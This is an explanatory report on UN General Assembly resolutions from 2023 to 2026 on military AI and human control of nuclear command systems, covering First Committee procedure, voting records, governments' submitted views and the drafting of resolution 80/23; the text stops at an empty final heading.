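# Human control of nuclear weapons in UN General Assembly resolutions on military AI, 2023 to 2026

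## How First Committee texts work and what nuclear command and control means

Each of the 193 member states of the United Nations has one vote in the General Assembly. Since 2023 the Assembly has adopted resolutions on autonomous weapons and on military uses of artificial intelligence (AI). On 1 December 2025 it adopted resolution 80/23, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), its first on AI in the systems governments use to command their nuclear weapons. These resolutions let the 184 members without nuclear weapons state a view on how far people should stay in control of those weapons, and the votes put the answers of the nine nuclear-armed members on record. How much a phrase matters depends on how the Assembly makes its texts and on which part of a nuclear command system the phrase covers.

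### From draft to resolution

The General Assembly opens a new session each September and numbers its resolutions by session, so 80/23 is number 23 of the eightieth session, which opened in 2025. Disarmament items go to the First Committee, one of six main committees, all open to every member state. According to the UN General Assembly's *Report of the First Committee* (2025), the committee held a general debate from 8 to 17 October 2025 and thematic discussions until 28 October. From 30 October to 6 November, it took "action" on the drafts, the UN term for voting on them or adopting them without a vote.

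One state or a small group, the main sponsor, submits a draft to the UN secretariat. The secretariat gives the draft an "L" number (for "limited distribution"). Resolution 80/23, for example, started as A/C.1/80/L.56. The secretariat needs at least 48 hours to issue a draft in the six official languages, according to committee guidelines in the United Nations' *Seventy-third session of the General Assembly*. Other states can co-sponsor a draft until it is adopted. Their names appear on the draft, in its addendum and in the meeting record, but not in the final published resolution.

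Most of the bargaining takes place in informal consultations, usually after the sponsor has submitted the draft. Delegations propose deletions and additions phrase by phrase. When they cannot agree on new wording, they often fall back on "agreed language", meaning wording the Assembly has adopted before. Such language carries more weight if it was adopted without a vote than if it passed by a majority. If the text changes, the secretariat issues a revised draft, marked "Rev.1". Consultations that a sponsor convenes leave no official record, so anyone who wants to know how a phrase was softened has to compare successive drafts and listen to what states say about them afterwards.

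The committee adopts a draft without a vote unless a delegation asks for one. Under the United Nations rules of procedure, any delegation can also ask for a separate vote on part of a text. If another delegation objects, the committee hears at most two speakers on each side and then votes on whether to divide the text. A separate vote lets a state oppose one paragraph and still support the whole, or show which paragraph led it to withhold support. The practice is common. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*, a press release on the 2025 session, counts 63 drafts, 49 of them with recorded votes, and 160 requests for votes on drafts or parts of drafts.

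States may explain their votes before or after the voting. The rules bar a sponsor from explaining its vote on its own text, so the recorded explanations over-represent states with doubts. A 1979 decision asks each delegation to explain its vote only once, either in the committee or in the plenary (the full Assembly), unless its two votes differ. The committee records of late October and early November are therefore the first place to look for a state's reasons.

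Every text the committee adopts goes to the plenary, which votes on it some weeks later. The two tallies often differ slightly. *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) gives the committee's November vote on the 2025 AI resolution as 115 in favour, 8 against and 44 abstentions. The plenary's December vote was 118, 9 and 44, so the number of states voting or abstaining rose from 167 to 171. Attendance explains much of these differences, because delegates miss votes and small missions cannot staff every meeting. A state that owes two full years of contributions can lose its vote until it pays or the Assembly grants an exemption. Governments also change their instructions between the two votes, which the 1979 decision allows for.

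Separate votes on individual paragraphs draw even fewer participants. In 2019, Reaching Critical Will's *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2019* recorded a committee vote of 151 to 6, with 22 abstentions, on a text about nuclear proliferation in the Middle East. The vote on one of its preambular paragraphs, the opening paragraphs that give reasons and context, was 159 to 3, with 5 abstentions. Twelve fewer states took part, but eight more voted in favour. A tally therefore needs to be labelled to show whether the vote took place in committee or plenary and whether it covered a single paragraph or the whole text.

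Abstentions do not count toward the majority. The committee needs a simple majority of the states voting yes or no, and the plenary needs two thirds of them for recommendations on the maintenance of international peace and security. In December 2025, 127 states voted yes or no, so even the two-thirds threshold was 85, and the 44 abstentions could not have blocked adoption. States that do not take part, unlike those that abstain, do not appear in the official result. A state that announces that it will not take part has the same legal standing as one whose delegate was out of the room.

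### What a resolution can do

General Assembly resolutions on disarmament are recommendations, not binding law. *Guidelines for United Nations Resolutions* (2020), a handbook from the UN's training institute, UNITAR, reprints a 1986 legal opinion in which the UN's lawyers wrote that, apart from decisions on the UN's own institutions, finances and administration, resolutions are "not legally binding even on those Members that vote in favour". A state's vote on human control over nuclear weapons therefore neither creates nor removes any legal duty for that state.

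Diplomats nonetheless argue hard over verbs, because the verb shows how much pressure the majority was willing to apply. "Takes note of" is the weakest. The Assembly confirmed in a 2001 decision that it expresses neither approval nor disapproval. "Encourages" and "invites" are mild requests, "calls upon" is firmer, "urges" is firmer still, and "demands" is about the strongest verb the Assembly uses. UNITAR lists many of these verbs without ranking them, so the order rests on diplomatic usage, and the rest of the sentence can shift the meaning. In resolution 80/23, for instance, the Assembly takes note of a statement by China and the United States on human control, but in the same paragraph it urges "other similar explicit declarations", which is hard to read as neutral.

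Even when the General Assembly "demands" something of governments, it is only making a recommendation, but its decisions about its own work take effect. The last operative paragraph of resolution 80/23 (operative paragraphs are the numbered ones, in which the Assembly acts) is such a decision. It puts AI in nuclear command systems on the provisional agenda of the Assembly's next session. States can submit a draft on a subject only if there is an agenda item for it. An item also lets sponsors return each year, tighten the wording, and make every government vote again or be recorded as absent.

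The Assembly can also ask the Secretary-General for a report, which implies that the subject will come back for discussion. It can create meetings and expert bodies too. *Disarmament in the General Assembly*, a page by the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA), lists a conference on a Middle East zone free of weapons of mass destruction (decided in 2018), a working group on information security (2020) and an expert group on arms in outer space (2022).

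Resolutions can also gradually shape expectations. Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group that has followed the committee since 2002, writes in *UN General Assembly First Committee* that resolutions can indicate emerging standards of behaviour and that those adopted by consensus can lay the groundwork for a treaty. A resolution that the states concerned have declined to support shows what the majority expects and which states do not accept it, but it is weak evidence of a shared standard.

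### The parts of a nuclear command system

Nuclear command, control and communications, or NC3, covers everything between the sensor that detects a missile launch and the crew that receives an order to fire. Its functions include situational awareness, planning, decision-making, force management and the execution of commands, according to *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus* (Mennesson and Harjani, 2026), a commentary from the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies in Singapore.

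Nuclear command and control starts with warning. Satellites detect the heat of rocket engines, and radars detect objects in flight. Image-recognition software could distinguish a launch from a harmless signal faster than an analyst can, but there is little real data to train it on. Mennesson and Harjani point out that a system may do well in simulated scenarios and still perform poorly in actual operations, and that an adversary who tampers with the training data could train it to ignore particular threats.

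In the next stage, assessment, officers compare the alarm with intelligence and data from other sensors to judge whether the attack is real, how large it is and who launched it. AI could merge these streams into a single picture. But that picture may no longer show how doubtful the original signal was, so officers could mistake an error from the warning stage for a fact.

Commanders then advise the leader. Software could draft the options, rank them, or predict how the other side will respond. People under pressure may rely too heavily on this output, partly because a machine's recommendation can seem more objective than a colleague's. Faster analysis could give a leader more time to think, or it could lead everyone to expect a faster answer. The Assembly warned of the second possibility in the preamble of 80/23, which refers to "shortened action and response windows".

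The decision to use nuclear weapons belongs to a head of state or government, or to a small group. AI enters this stage only if a government lets a machine make the choice or trigger it, for example by arranging for a launch if contact with the leadership is lost. The next stage is transmission, in which an authenticated order has to reach submarines, missile crews or aircraft. AI could reroute messages around damaged links or detect intruders in the network. But it would also give intruders something new to attack, and a malfunction could in principle block a genuine order or pass on a false one.

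How much of this is already happening depends on the definition of AI. Mennesson and Harjani use the term only for systems trained on large datasets, not for those that follow pre-programmed rules. According to *AI and nuclear command control and communications P5 perspectives* (2024), the nuclear-weapons states already use techniques in NC3 that count as AI in the broader sense, and today's deep-learning models, which learn patterns from data, would bring a different and larger set of problems. Resolution 80/23 does not define AI, so it mostly concerns future purchases unless the term is read broadly enough to include equipment that has been in service for years.

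### Control of the decision and control of the system

The phrase "human control" can mean that a human makes the decision to use nuclear weapons. It can also mean that humans control the whole system that leads up to that decision and carries it out.

Suppose that only a president can order a launch. One program has classified a radar track as an attack, another has assigned a confidence level to that classification, a third has ranked the possible responses, and six minutes remain to decide. If the president picks the top option, a human has made the decision, but whether humans controlled the system depends on whether anyone involved understood the software's output well enough to doubt it and had the time and authority to act on that doubt.

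Official statements differ in how much of nuclear command and control they place under human control. In November 2024 China and the United States affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". France and the United Kingdom use a wider formula, which covers "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" and so includes warning and advice before a decision and transmission after it. The UN General Assembly went further in operative paragraph 1 of resolution 80/23, which demanded human control and oversight over the command, control and communications systems.

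Commentary often conflates human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons with human control over the whole command and control system. Klare summarises the 2025 resolution as a call for humans to keep ultimate control over the use of nuclear weapons, which is closer to the Chinese–American formula than to operative paragraph 1. Mennesson and Harjani present the resolution as building on the Chinese–American understanding, which is fair politically, but the resolution goes much further. A government can promise that a human will decide without changing any sensor or program, whereas a promise about the whole system covers some of the most secret equipment a state owns. Mennesson and Harjani also note that how to define human control and what would count as oversight remain open questions.

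Loose control of a system also does not guarantee control of the decision. Officers could supervise every component of a system that launches by itself under conditions set in advance, and someone might call that oversight even if a human could only halt it. The Assembly addressed this case separately in operative paragraph 2, urging states to affirm that their systems "will not autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons".

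### Whose weapons, and for how long

The phrase "pending the total elimination of nuclear weapons" appears, with small variations, in all three operative paragraphs of resolution 80/23 that deal with human control, and once in the preamble. It addresses a worry among states that want the weapons abolished that a demand for human control could sound like consent to keeping them, provided their owners handle them carefully. Measures that make nuclear use less likely but leave the arsenals in place are called risk reduction. The sponsors present these measures as interim steps and describe them in the preamble as "not a substitute for nuclear disarmament". The phrase sets no date, so the demand applies for as long as the weapons exist.

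The texts and the debates around them also use three labels for states. The *nuclear-weapon States* are the five recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968: the United States, Russia, China, France and the United Kingdom. They are also the five permanent members of the Security Council, so some works call them the "P5", such as *Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI–nuclear nexus* (2025), from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). The *nuclear-armed states* are those five together with India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. Many writers use "nuclear-weapon States" and "nuclear-armed states" interchangeably, but in a resolution the choice affects which states are covered. Operative paragraph 1 of resolution 80/23 names no addressee, so it covers any nuclear weapon, whoever owns it. In operative paragraph 2 the Assembly urges "nuclear-weapon States"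 to publish their policies, which under the treaty's definition excludes India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea.

*Umbrella states* have no nuclear weapons of their own and rely on an ally's for protection. They include most NATO members, Japan, South Korea and Australia. These states have no launch decision to keep under human control, but their security plans depend on an ally's command system working. A demand about that system therefore concerns them in a way that it does not concern states outside such arrangements, such as Mexico and Austria.

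## 2023 and 2024: autonomous weapons, military AI and the nuclear resolutions

Before resolution 80/23, the General Assembly had adopted three resolutions on AI and weapons. Two concern lethal autonomous weapons systems, which select and engage targets without further human action, and the third concerns military AI in general. In all three the Assembly warned that the technology could lower the threshold for conflict, and in 2024 it added warnings about miscalculation and escalation. None of the three contains the word "nuclear". Nuclear command entered this series of documents in the spring of 2025, when the Secretary-General asked governments for their views on military AI and at least ten raised it.

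### Two resolutions on autonomous weapons

Governments had been discussing autonomous weapons in Geneva for years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. The Group of Governmental Experts that holds these discussions decides by consensus, so a single party can hold up its work. Human Rights Watch (2024) argued for bringing the subject to the General Assembly because any member state can take part there, and because the Assembly could take up concerns neglected in Geneva, including ethics, human rights law, proliferation and the risk of a lower threshold for conflict.

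The UN General Assembly adopted its first resolution on autonomous weapons, *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (resolution 78/241), on 22 December 2023. The resolution comes closest to mentioning nuclear risk in its preamble, which expresses concern about "lowering the threshold for conflict". This means that governments might start fighting sooner, for instance because they would put fewer of their own soldiers in danger. A war that starts more easily could eventually become a nuclear one, but the Assembly did not state this in the resolution.

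In resolution 78/241, the Assembly addressed human control only by asking the Secretary-General to collect states' views on several matters, including "the role of humans in the use of force". It set no requirements for human control.

Both resolutions on autonomous weapons refer the substantive issues back to the Geneva group, which works under a treaty on conventional weapons. Neither defines an autonomous weapons system, so neither expressly excludes one with a nuclear warhead, such as an uncrewed underwater craft. Most of a nuclear command system falls outside the subject of autonomous weapons anyway, because components such as early-warning radars and communications links do not select and engage targets, however much AI they contain.

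The arguments over the 2023 text were not about nuclear weapons either. Egypt voted in favour and said that an algorithm must not have full control of decisions to kill or harm people. According to the Convention on Cluster Munitions' *First Committee Report 2023* (2023), Egypt wanted to preserve human responsibility for any use of lethal force, with any weapon. That principle is broad enough to cover a nuclear launch, though Egypt did not mention one. Russia voted against the text. According to CADE's *UN First Committee adopts draft resolution on lethal autonomous weapons*, Russia objected that the text would undermine the Geneva group and ignored the useful role such weapons can play in defence.

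A year later Austria and 26 co-sponsors, by the count of the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots, submitted a follow-up. The Assembly adopted it on 2 December 2024 as resolution 79/62, *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2024). The Assembly's stated concerns now also included "exacerbating existing conflicts and humanitarian crises", "miscalculations" and the "escalation of conflicts". Arms Control Today's *UN Moves to Expand Autonomous Weapons Discussions* treats this as much the same warning as in 2023, which is right for autonomous weapons. The additions matter a little more for nuclear risk, because "miscalculation" and "escalation" are the terms usually used for how a crisis could end in nuclear use, though they also describe what can go wrong in a border clash.

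Two other paragraphs in the 2024 preamble relate indirectly to human control of nuclear weapons. In one, the Assembly stressed the importance of the human role in the use of force, "to ensure responsibility and accountability". In the other, it reaffirmed that states must not use "any weapon" that they cannot use in compliance with international humanitarian law, the law that governs the conduct of war. Read literally, "any weapon" includes nuclear weapons, but the paragraph concerns the lawfulness of a use and does not address whether a person or a machine makes the decision. No delegation asked for a separate vote on either paragraph, although the committee voted separately on 19 others in the text.

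The main practical step in 79/62 was to convene two days of open informal consultations in New York, which the UN set for 12 and 13 May 2025. Stop Killer Robots hoped that states would use the consultations to discuss ethics and human rights, which were not the main focus in Geneva, and so help prepare for a treaty. Alexander Kmentt, the Austrian diplomat who led on the text, told Arms Control Today that the Geneva talks had to progress to treaty negotiations. He said regulation also needed momentum in other forums, such as the General Assembly, but neither he nor Stop Killer Robots was looking for a place to discuss nuclear command.

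The table lists votes in favour, votes against and abstentions, in that order, for the two resolutions and for the military AI resolution discussed next. Reaching Critical Will collected the figures.

| Resolution | First Committee, whole text | Plenary, whole text | Plenary, paragraph on the threshold for conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 78/241, autonomous weapons (2023) | 164–5–8 | 152–4–11 | 137–1–14 |
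| 79/62, autonomous weapons (2024) | 161–3–13 | 166–3–15 | 145–1–11 |
| 79/239, military AI (2024) | 165–2–6 | 159–2–5 | 145–1–5 |

The plenary voted on 78/241 and 79/239 in the last days before Christmas. Fewer states took part than in committee, so the fall in yes votes (from 164 to 152 and from 165 to 159) is poor evidence that support had weakened. The paragraph on the threshold for conflict, a general warning that military technology could make war more likely, was close to uncontroversial, with only one state voting against it each time.

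### The resolution on military AI

The General Assembly first took up military AI as a separate subject in 2024, according to UNODA's *Artificial intelligence in the military domain*. Smaller groups of states had already discussed it outside the UN. The most important of these discussions for the Assembly's 2024 resolution took place at the summits on Responsible Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain (REAIM), held in The Hague in February 2023 and in Seoul in September 2024. Digital Policy Alert's *Adopted UN resolution on the implications of artificial intelligence in military domain* traces the resolution to these summits and says the Netherlands and South Korea proposed it. The First Committee adopted the text on 6 November 2024, and the plenary adopted it on 24 December as resolution 79/239.

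The UN General Assembly's *Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications* (2024) covers AI in weapons and in "systems that support military operations", at every stage from before design to decommissioning. On any ordinary reading, that includes the software of a nuclear command system, although no paragraph deals specifically with nuclear command. The resolution also notes possible implications for "arms control, disarmament and non-proliferation", fields in which nuclear weapons are the largest subject. It expressly excludes civilian AI, and it largely leaves out autonomous weapons by asking the Secretary-General to concentrate on other areas when collecting states' views.

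This is not because the drafters avoided detail. They listed eleven stages in the life of an AI system and specified that biased data could do harm related to gender, race and age.

Two preambular paragraphs come closest. In the eighth, the Assembly listed among the risks "miscalculation, lowering the threshold for conflict and escalation of conflict". In the ninth, it was "mindful" that states need safeguards, some of which should "relate to human judgment and control over the use of force". The ninth paragraph is weaker than the demand in resolution 80/23 a year later. It is part of the preamble, so it contains no request or demand. A safeguard could also "relate to" human control without ensuring it. And "the use of force" most naturally means the decision to fire and its execution, which leaves out the earlier warning and assessment on which a leader would depend.

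Even so, the ninth paragraph met slightly more resistance than the one on escalation. In the plenary, 143 states voted for it, 2 voted against and 6 abstained. Reaching Critical Will lists thirteen separate votes on paragraphs of this resolution and names Russia, Iran and Israel as the states that asked for them.

In the operative paragraphs, the Assembly affirmed that international law applies to military AI, encouraged states to study and discuss the subject, called on them to help developing countries, and asked for the Secretary-General's report, but it placed no limit on any use of AI.

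### How the text came about, and the reasons for its scope

Twenty-two states, including the United States, the United Kingdom and France, submitted the draft on 16 October 2024 as UN General Assembly document A/C.1/79/L.43. The resolution adopted in December has the same wording, so no nuclear language was removed after the draft was submitted. Neither text mentions nuclear weapons. There is no official record of the sponsors' discussions before 16 October, so it is impossible to tell from the documents whether a delegation proposed a sentence on nuclear weapons and was refused.

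The omission is still a little surprising, because many of the sponsors knew the subject. The United States, the United Kingdom and France had promised in 2022 to keep humans involved in nuclear decisions. Chile, Germany, Greece and South Korea, all among the first 22 sponsors, wrote to the Secretary-General about AI in nuclear command within six months of submitting the draft. None of these four explained why the resolution did not mention it. Later in November, after the committee had voted, China and the United States affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

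States did give reasons for other choices about scope in their replies, which are included in the UN Secretary-General's *Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications* (2025). The replies date from March and April 2025, some months after the votes, so they show what governments thought of the subject rather than how the negotiations went. Austria, a sponsor, wrote that 79/239 did not focus on autonomous weapons because the UN had discussed them since 2013 and a growing majority wanted rules on them. The Netherlands called the two discussions "complementary and mutually beneficial". South Korea defended a broad and gradual approach, arguing that it would be premature to define the course of AI governance narrowly, or to set up binding rules, before states shared an understanding of responsible military AI.

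Egypt and Mexico disagreed with the treatment of autonomous weapons. Egypt considered these weapons the most pressing threat in the field and believed no meaningful discussion of military AI could overlook them. Mexico wanted them to be an integral part of the same exchanges.

The word "responsible", which recurs throughout 79/239, drew more objections. Iran found "responsible application" too abstract and open to political misuse, and proposed "peaceful application" instead. Mexico warned that the word must not amount to tacit acceptance of autonomous, AI-enabled military capabilities. Russia wrote that Western countries were promoting a concept unknown to international law. It also thought the Geneva expert group was the best forum for military AI as a whole and called the REAIM summits divisive, although it said it welcomed the adoption of 79/239.

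None of these objections concerns nuclear weapons, and there is no hint in the recorded arguments that the resolution could have addressed nuclear command.

The Assembly also linked 79/239 to the Pact for the Future, a broad declaration adopted by heads of state and government in September 2024 as resolution 79/1. In 79/239 it took note of their decision to keep assessing the "existing and potential risks" of military AI, as well as possible opportunities. Italy's reply places this decision in action 27 of the Pact, on emerging technologies. As restated in 79/239, the decision names no type of weapon and does not mention human control. In the plenary, 146 states voted to keep the paragraph, none opposed it and 5 abstained. Argentina has formally dissociated itself from the Pact and wrote in 2025 that the reference did not commit it to anything.

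### The nuclear resolutions of the same two sessions

The Assembly also adopts resolutions on nuclear weapons each year, and wording on AI could have gone into these instead. The most likely places were Japan's annual resolution on a roadmap to a world without nuclear weapons, the New Agenda Coalition's resolution (the coalition is a group of states, including Mexico, that presses the nuclear powers to disarm faster), and India's "Reducing nuclear danger".

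On 27 October 2023 several sponsors explained what was new in their drafts. Japan, the United States and the New Agenda Coalition did not mention AI in their presentations, according to the meeting record (UN General Assembly, *First Committee, 25th meeting*, 2023). Japan said its draft put more emphasis on assurances that nuclear states will not attack non-nuclear states, and contained more concrete measures on transparency. The United States, a co-sponsor of Japan's text, praised its references to recent meetings under the Non-Proliferation Treaty and its encouragement of further nuclear-weapon-free zones. Mexico, speaking for the New Agenda Coalition, said the coalition's draft included elements from the same treaty meetings.

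Sponsors use these introductory speeches to highlight the changes they want other delegations to notice, so AI was not a change these sponsors wanted to highlight in 2023. A long draft could still contain a passing phrase on emerging technologies that a five-minute speech left out.

Reaching Critical Will's lists for 2023 and 2024 contain no draft resolution on lowering operational readiness, meaning how quickly a state can launch its weapons, so there was no such text to amend in either session. Such a resolution would have been another natural place for language on human control, because faster software and shorter decision times are directly relevant to readiness.

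The plenary results for the three nuclear resolutions look very different from those for the AI resolutions.

| Nuclear resolution | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Japan, roadmap to a world without nuclear weapons | 148–7–29 | 152–6–28 |
| New Agenda Coalition, disarmament commitments | 133–26–25 | 137–35–15 |
| India, "Reducing nuclear danger" | 122–49–13 | 124–50–11 |

Two states voted against the broad AI resolution of 2024, compared with 50 against India's nuclear text. Delegations that disagree about nuclear weapons also request separate votes on individual paragraphs of nuclear texts, and in 2024 the First Committee held 18 such votes on Japan's draft. A sponsor who wanted nearly every state to support a first resolution on military AI therefore had a good reason to leave nuclear weapons out. This may be why the Netherlands and South Korea kept to general terms, but that is a guess,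 since neither gave this reason in its reply to the Secretary-General.

### What governments wrote about nuclear command in 2025

The request for views in resolution 79/239 turned out to matter more for nuclear weapons than anything else in the text. The UN's disarmament office wrote to governments on 12 February 2025. The resulting report, A/80/78, dated 5 June 2025, contains the replies that arrived by 11 April, from 31 member states and the European Union. The request was for views on the opportunities and challenges of military AI in general, so governments that wrote about nuclear command chose to raise it themselves.

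Chile, Egypt, Germany, Greece, Indonesia, Japan, New Zealand, Pakistan, Peru and South Korea raised AI in connection with nuclear weapons, but they differed on what should stay under human control. Chile and South Korea used the broad wording that France, the United Kingdom and the United States had adopted in 2022, which covers every action critical to "informing and executing" a decision on nuclear use. Both added that this was "without prejudice" to the goal of a world free of nuclear weapons. Their two sentences are so alike that they probably have a common source. The reservation serves the same purpose as "pending the total elimination of nuclear weapons" in resolution 80/23.

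Japan welcomed the 2022 promise and called on the other nuclear-weapon States, Russia and China, to follow suit. China had affirmed human control jointly with the United States five months earlier, but the 2022 promise is wider than that affirmation.

Indonesia and New Zealand both asked for "meaningful human control" over nuclear weapons and their delivery systems until the weapons are eliminated. New Zealand attributed this position to the parties to the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which bans nuclear weapons. Indonesia directed its request to all nine "nuclear-armed States". It also called the possible integration of AI into nuclear command an existential risk and said it would raise the danger of intentional, inadvertent and accidental use. In the same reply, Indonesia conceded that states have yet to agree on what "meaningful" control entails in practice.

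Greece came closest to describing how things could go wrong. It called the integration of AI into nuclear command and control and decision support "one of the most alarming challenges" in the field. It worried that governments might delegate decisions about deterrence to software, or even let it start the procedures for nuclear use. It asked for human oversight and involvement in such decisions and for protection against cyberattack. Germany was more reserved, seeing possible "serious repercussions for strategic stability or nuclear escalation" but considering the scientific and political debate to be still at an early stage. Peru wrote only that the implications for nuclear weapons made meaningful human control even more necessary.

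Egypt wanted governments to rank the military uses of AI by how dangerous they are. It put command and control and target selection near the top, and logistics, intelligence and surveillance lower because it considered them less disruptive. It wrote that greater autonomy in nuclear weapons and in advanced conventional weapons such as hypersonic missiles would create "unknown risks".

Pakistan would have ranked surveillance higher. It argued that if AI makes it easier for a state to find its opponent's nuclear forces, that state may become falsely confident that it could destroy them in a first strike. The danger would then come from software that plays no direct part in the launch decision and that its owner may not count as part of a nuclear system. This is a serious problem for any rule that covers only nuclear command, because a state could comply fully and still alarm its neighbour.

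Of the ten replies, Pakistan's discusses the subject most fully. Pakistan argued that deterrence depends on human rationality, perception and political judgement, so a system with less room for them is more likely to escalate by accident. It extended the concern to conventional weapons, arguing that automated responses could make the size and duration of a conventional clash between two nuclear-armed neighbours hard to control. It also mentioned early-warning systems that malfunction or that an enemy feeds with false data.

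It backed this with proposals. In 2023 Pakistan had suggested a new agenda item on military AI in the Conference on Disarmament, the UN-linked negotiating body in Geneva. In 2025 it said what states might negotiate there:

- a commitment to keep human control and not to replace human judgement in decisions on the use of nuclear weapons
- a ban on using AI to manipulate the data of nuclear command systems or to target those systems
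- restraint in deploying AI capabilities that could start pre-emptive strikes.

The ban on targeting goes beyond anything in the other nine replies, since it would protect an opponent's command system as well as restrain a state's own. The choice of forum is less ambitious, because the Conference on Disarmament works by consensus and any member could stop the talks. Pakistan praised the consensus rule as a safeguard for every state's vital interests.

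Five other nuclear-armed states, China, France, India, Israel and Russia, replied to the Secretary-General but did not write about nuclear command. The report contains no reply from the United States or North Korea. China asked for "relevant weapons systems" to be under human control but did not repeat its affirmation of the previous November. France set out general principles for human control and a responsible chain of command but did not restate its 2022 nuclear promise. Since the question did not mention nuclear weapons, these omissions do not show that the governments opposed human control over them. The Netherlands, which had led the work on the resolution, mentioned nuclear weapons only to say that AI might make them easier for terrorists and criminals to produce.

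Russia's reply is still relevant because it discusses control over AI weapons in general. Russia wrote that humans always remain responsible for decisions to use force, but that each state should choose its own methods of control and "direct control need not be the only option". It said that either a human operator or "an upper-level control system" should be able to intervene and switch a system off. On that view, it might be enough for one machine to supervise another. Russia also rejected the term "meaningful human control", arguing that it has no legal bearing and only politicises discussion. Indonesia, New Zealand, Pakistan and Peru had all used that term. If a nuclear resolution had been based on it, Russia would have objected to the wording before states discussed the substance.

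In his summary of the replies, the UN Secretary-General recorded that several states had stressed human control over nuclear weapons and were concerned about AI in nuclear command systems, and that there was a suggestion for the Conference on Disarmament to discuss AI and nuclear weapons. For his part, he urged all nine nuclear-armed states to agree that, until the weapons are eliminated, "any decision on nuclear use be made by humans, not machines". This was less than Chile or South Korea had asked for, since it covers the decision but not the systems that inform it. He also recommended that the General Assembly take concrete steps at its next session, which opened in September 2025, towards a dedicated process on military AI as a whole.

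## Autumn 2025: the resolution on AI in nuclear command and control

Mexico initiated the first General Assembly resolution on AI in nuclear command. It began consulting other governments in July 2025, a month after the Secretary-General published states' views on military AI. On 16 October it submitted draft A/C.1/80/L.56 together with Austria, El Salvador, Kazakhstan, Kiribati and Malta. The First Committee adopted the draft on 31 October, according to the United Nations list of its decisions (Klare gives the date as 6 November). The plenary adopted it as resolution 80/23 on 1 December, by 118 votes to 9 with 44 abstentions.

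### The sponsors and the October debate

Ten more states co-sponsored the draft: Bolivia, Brazil, Chile, Colombia, Costa Rica, the Dominican Republic, Equatorial Guinea, Honduras, Indonesia and Ireland. None of the sixteen sponsors has nuclear weapons or belongs to NATO, and the six that submitted the draft are all parties to the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons. By contrast, the sponsors of the 2024 resolution on military AI included the United States, the United Kingdom and France.

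Mexico was not among the ten governments that had raised AI and nuclear weapons with the Secretary-General that spring. Only two of the ten, Chile and Indonesia, became sponsors of the resolution. The other eight included nuclear-armed Pakistan and four countries under the US nuclear umbrella (Germany, Greece, Japan and South Korea).

By autumn 2025, AI in nuclear command and control was a prominent subject at the UN. On 24 September, Secretary-General António Guterres told the Security Council that "Humanity's fate cannot be left to an algorithm", as Klare reports. In *We Can Build Bunkers for the "Balance of Terror"*, an editorial on the First Committee's October debate, Acheson (2025) wrote that more delegations than ever were worried about AI in nuclear command. Cameroon said that no algorithm should decide the fate of humanity. Mozambique and many others wanted nuclear weapons and their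 delivery systems to stay under "meaningful human control" until states eliminate them.

Mozambique also argued that most safeguards predate "the age of algorithmic warfare". It said decision-support software had already spread through early-warning and command systems, shortening the time for decisions and eroding human judgement. This claim is stronger than any in the resolution, whose sponsors wrote about what AI "could" do. The nuclear-weapon States use older kinds of AI in these systems, but there is little public information on how widely they use newer software.

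In the debate, Mexico was sceptical of military AI in general. According to Acheson (2025), in *Tech Won't Save Us*, it urged governments to avoid "a narrative of the benefits" of the technology for military purposes and argued that talk of efficiency only encourages more efficient militarization. In the same weeks, the United States told the committee that attempts to control AI through the UN were counterproductive, so it was likely to resist any text Mexico wrote, however mild.

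Mexico presented the draft on 30 October. According to UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 21st plenary meeting* (2025), an automatic transcript that may contain errors, Mexico said that delegations had often raised the subject in disarmament forums, and singled out the Non-Aligned Movement, a grouping of about 120 mostly developing countries. It asked delegations to read every measure in the draft in the expectation of complete nuclear disarmament. It said that the text came from proposals it had received since July and belonged to the delegations. Mexico warned that the result could be catastrophic if the Assembly did not begin to address the problem.

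Mexico also stressed that the draft would have no budgetary implications and would create no new mechanism or process. The UN was short of money that autumn. At the same meeting, Brazil explained that its proposed expert group on verifying nuclear disarmament would first meet in 2027, so that it would need no funds in 2026. Russia still cited the UN's financial crisis in opposing the group, and the United States later objected to its cost. Governments had no such reason to vote against Mexico's draft, but the draft also created no body to continue the work.

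### How the text changed before submission

The text did not change between its submission on 16 October and its adoption. The UN General Assembly library record of the draft gives the same title as the resolution. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026) prints the operative paragraphs under the draft's number and date, and they match the adopted ones word for word. The committee's report to the plenary refers to L.56 without a revision mark. Sponsors of another draft that session did revise theirs, and Reaching Critical Will lists it as L.48/Rev.1. Small variations in the title in press reports, such as Klare's "communication systems", are errors, not traces of an earlier version.

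Mexico had made its changes earlier, in the consultations between July and mid-October. The committee's published documents on the resolution begin with L.56, so the evidence for these changes comes from delegates. Three of them mentioned the changes when they explained their votes on 3 November, according to UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025), which is also an automatic transcript:

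- Egypt, which voted in favour, regretted that the text had given up a considerable part of its ambition on nuclear disarmament and on "disciplined nuclear risk reduction".
- Switzerland, which also voted in favour, commended Mexico for focusing and balancing the text better during the consultations to broaden support.
- Japan, which abstained, said it valued Mexico's revisions and its efforts to engage with states of different views.

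These states wanted different things from the resolution, so their agreement is good evidence that Mexico moderated the text to win votes. None of them identified a phrase that Mexico had added or removed. Egypt, whose complaint was about disarmament and risk reduction, did not say that the demand for human control had once been stronger. The word "meaningful", which many delegations used in October, does not appear in the resolution, but no draft or delegate's account shows that Mexico ever included it.

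Egypt also objected to the framing. The title begins "Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence", but Egypt said the risks were real, not merely possible. It believed they extended across the whole life cycle of nuclear weapons, while the sponsors had addressed only command, control and communications. It was also disappointed that Mexico's concessions had not won over the nuclear-weapon States, which had "turned their back" on the text. None of the five voted in favour.

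### Disarmament, speed and unreliable software

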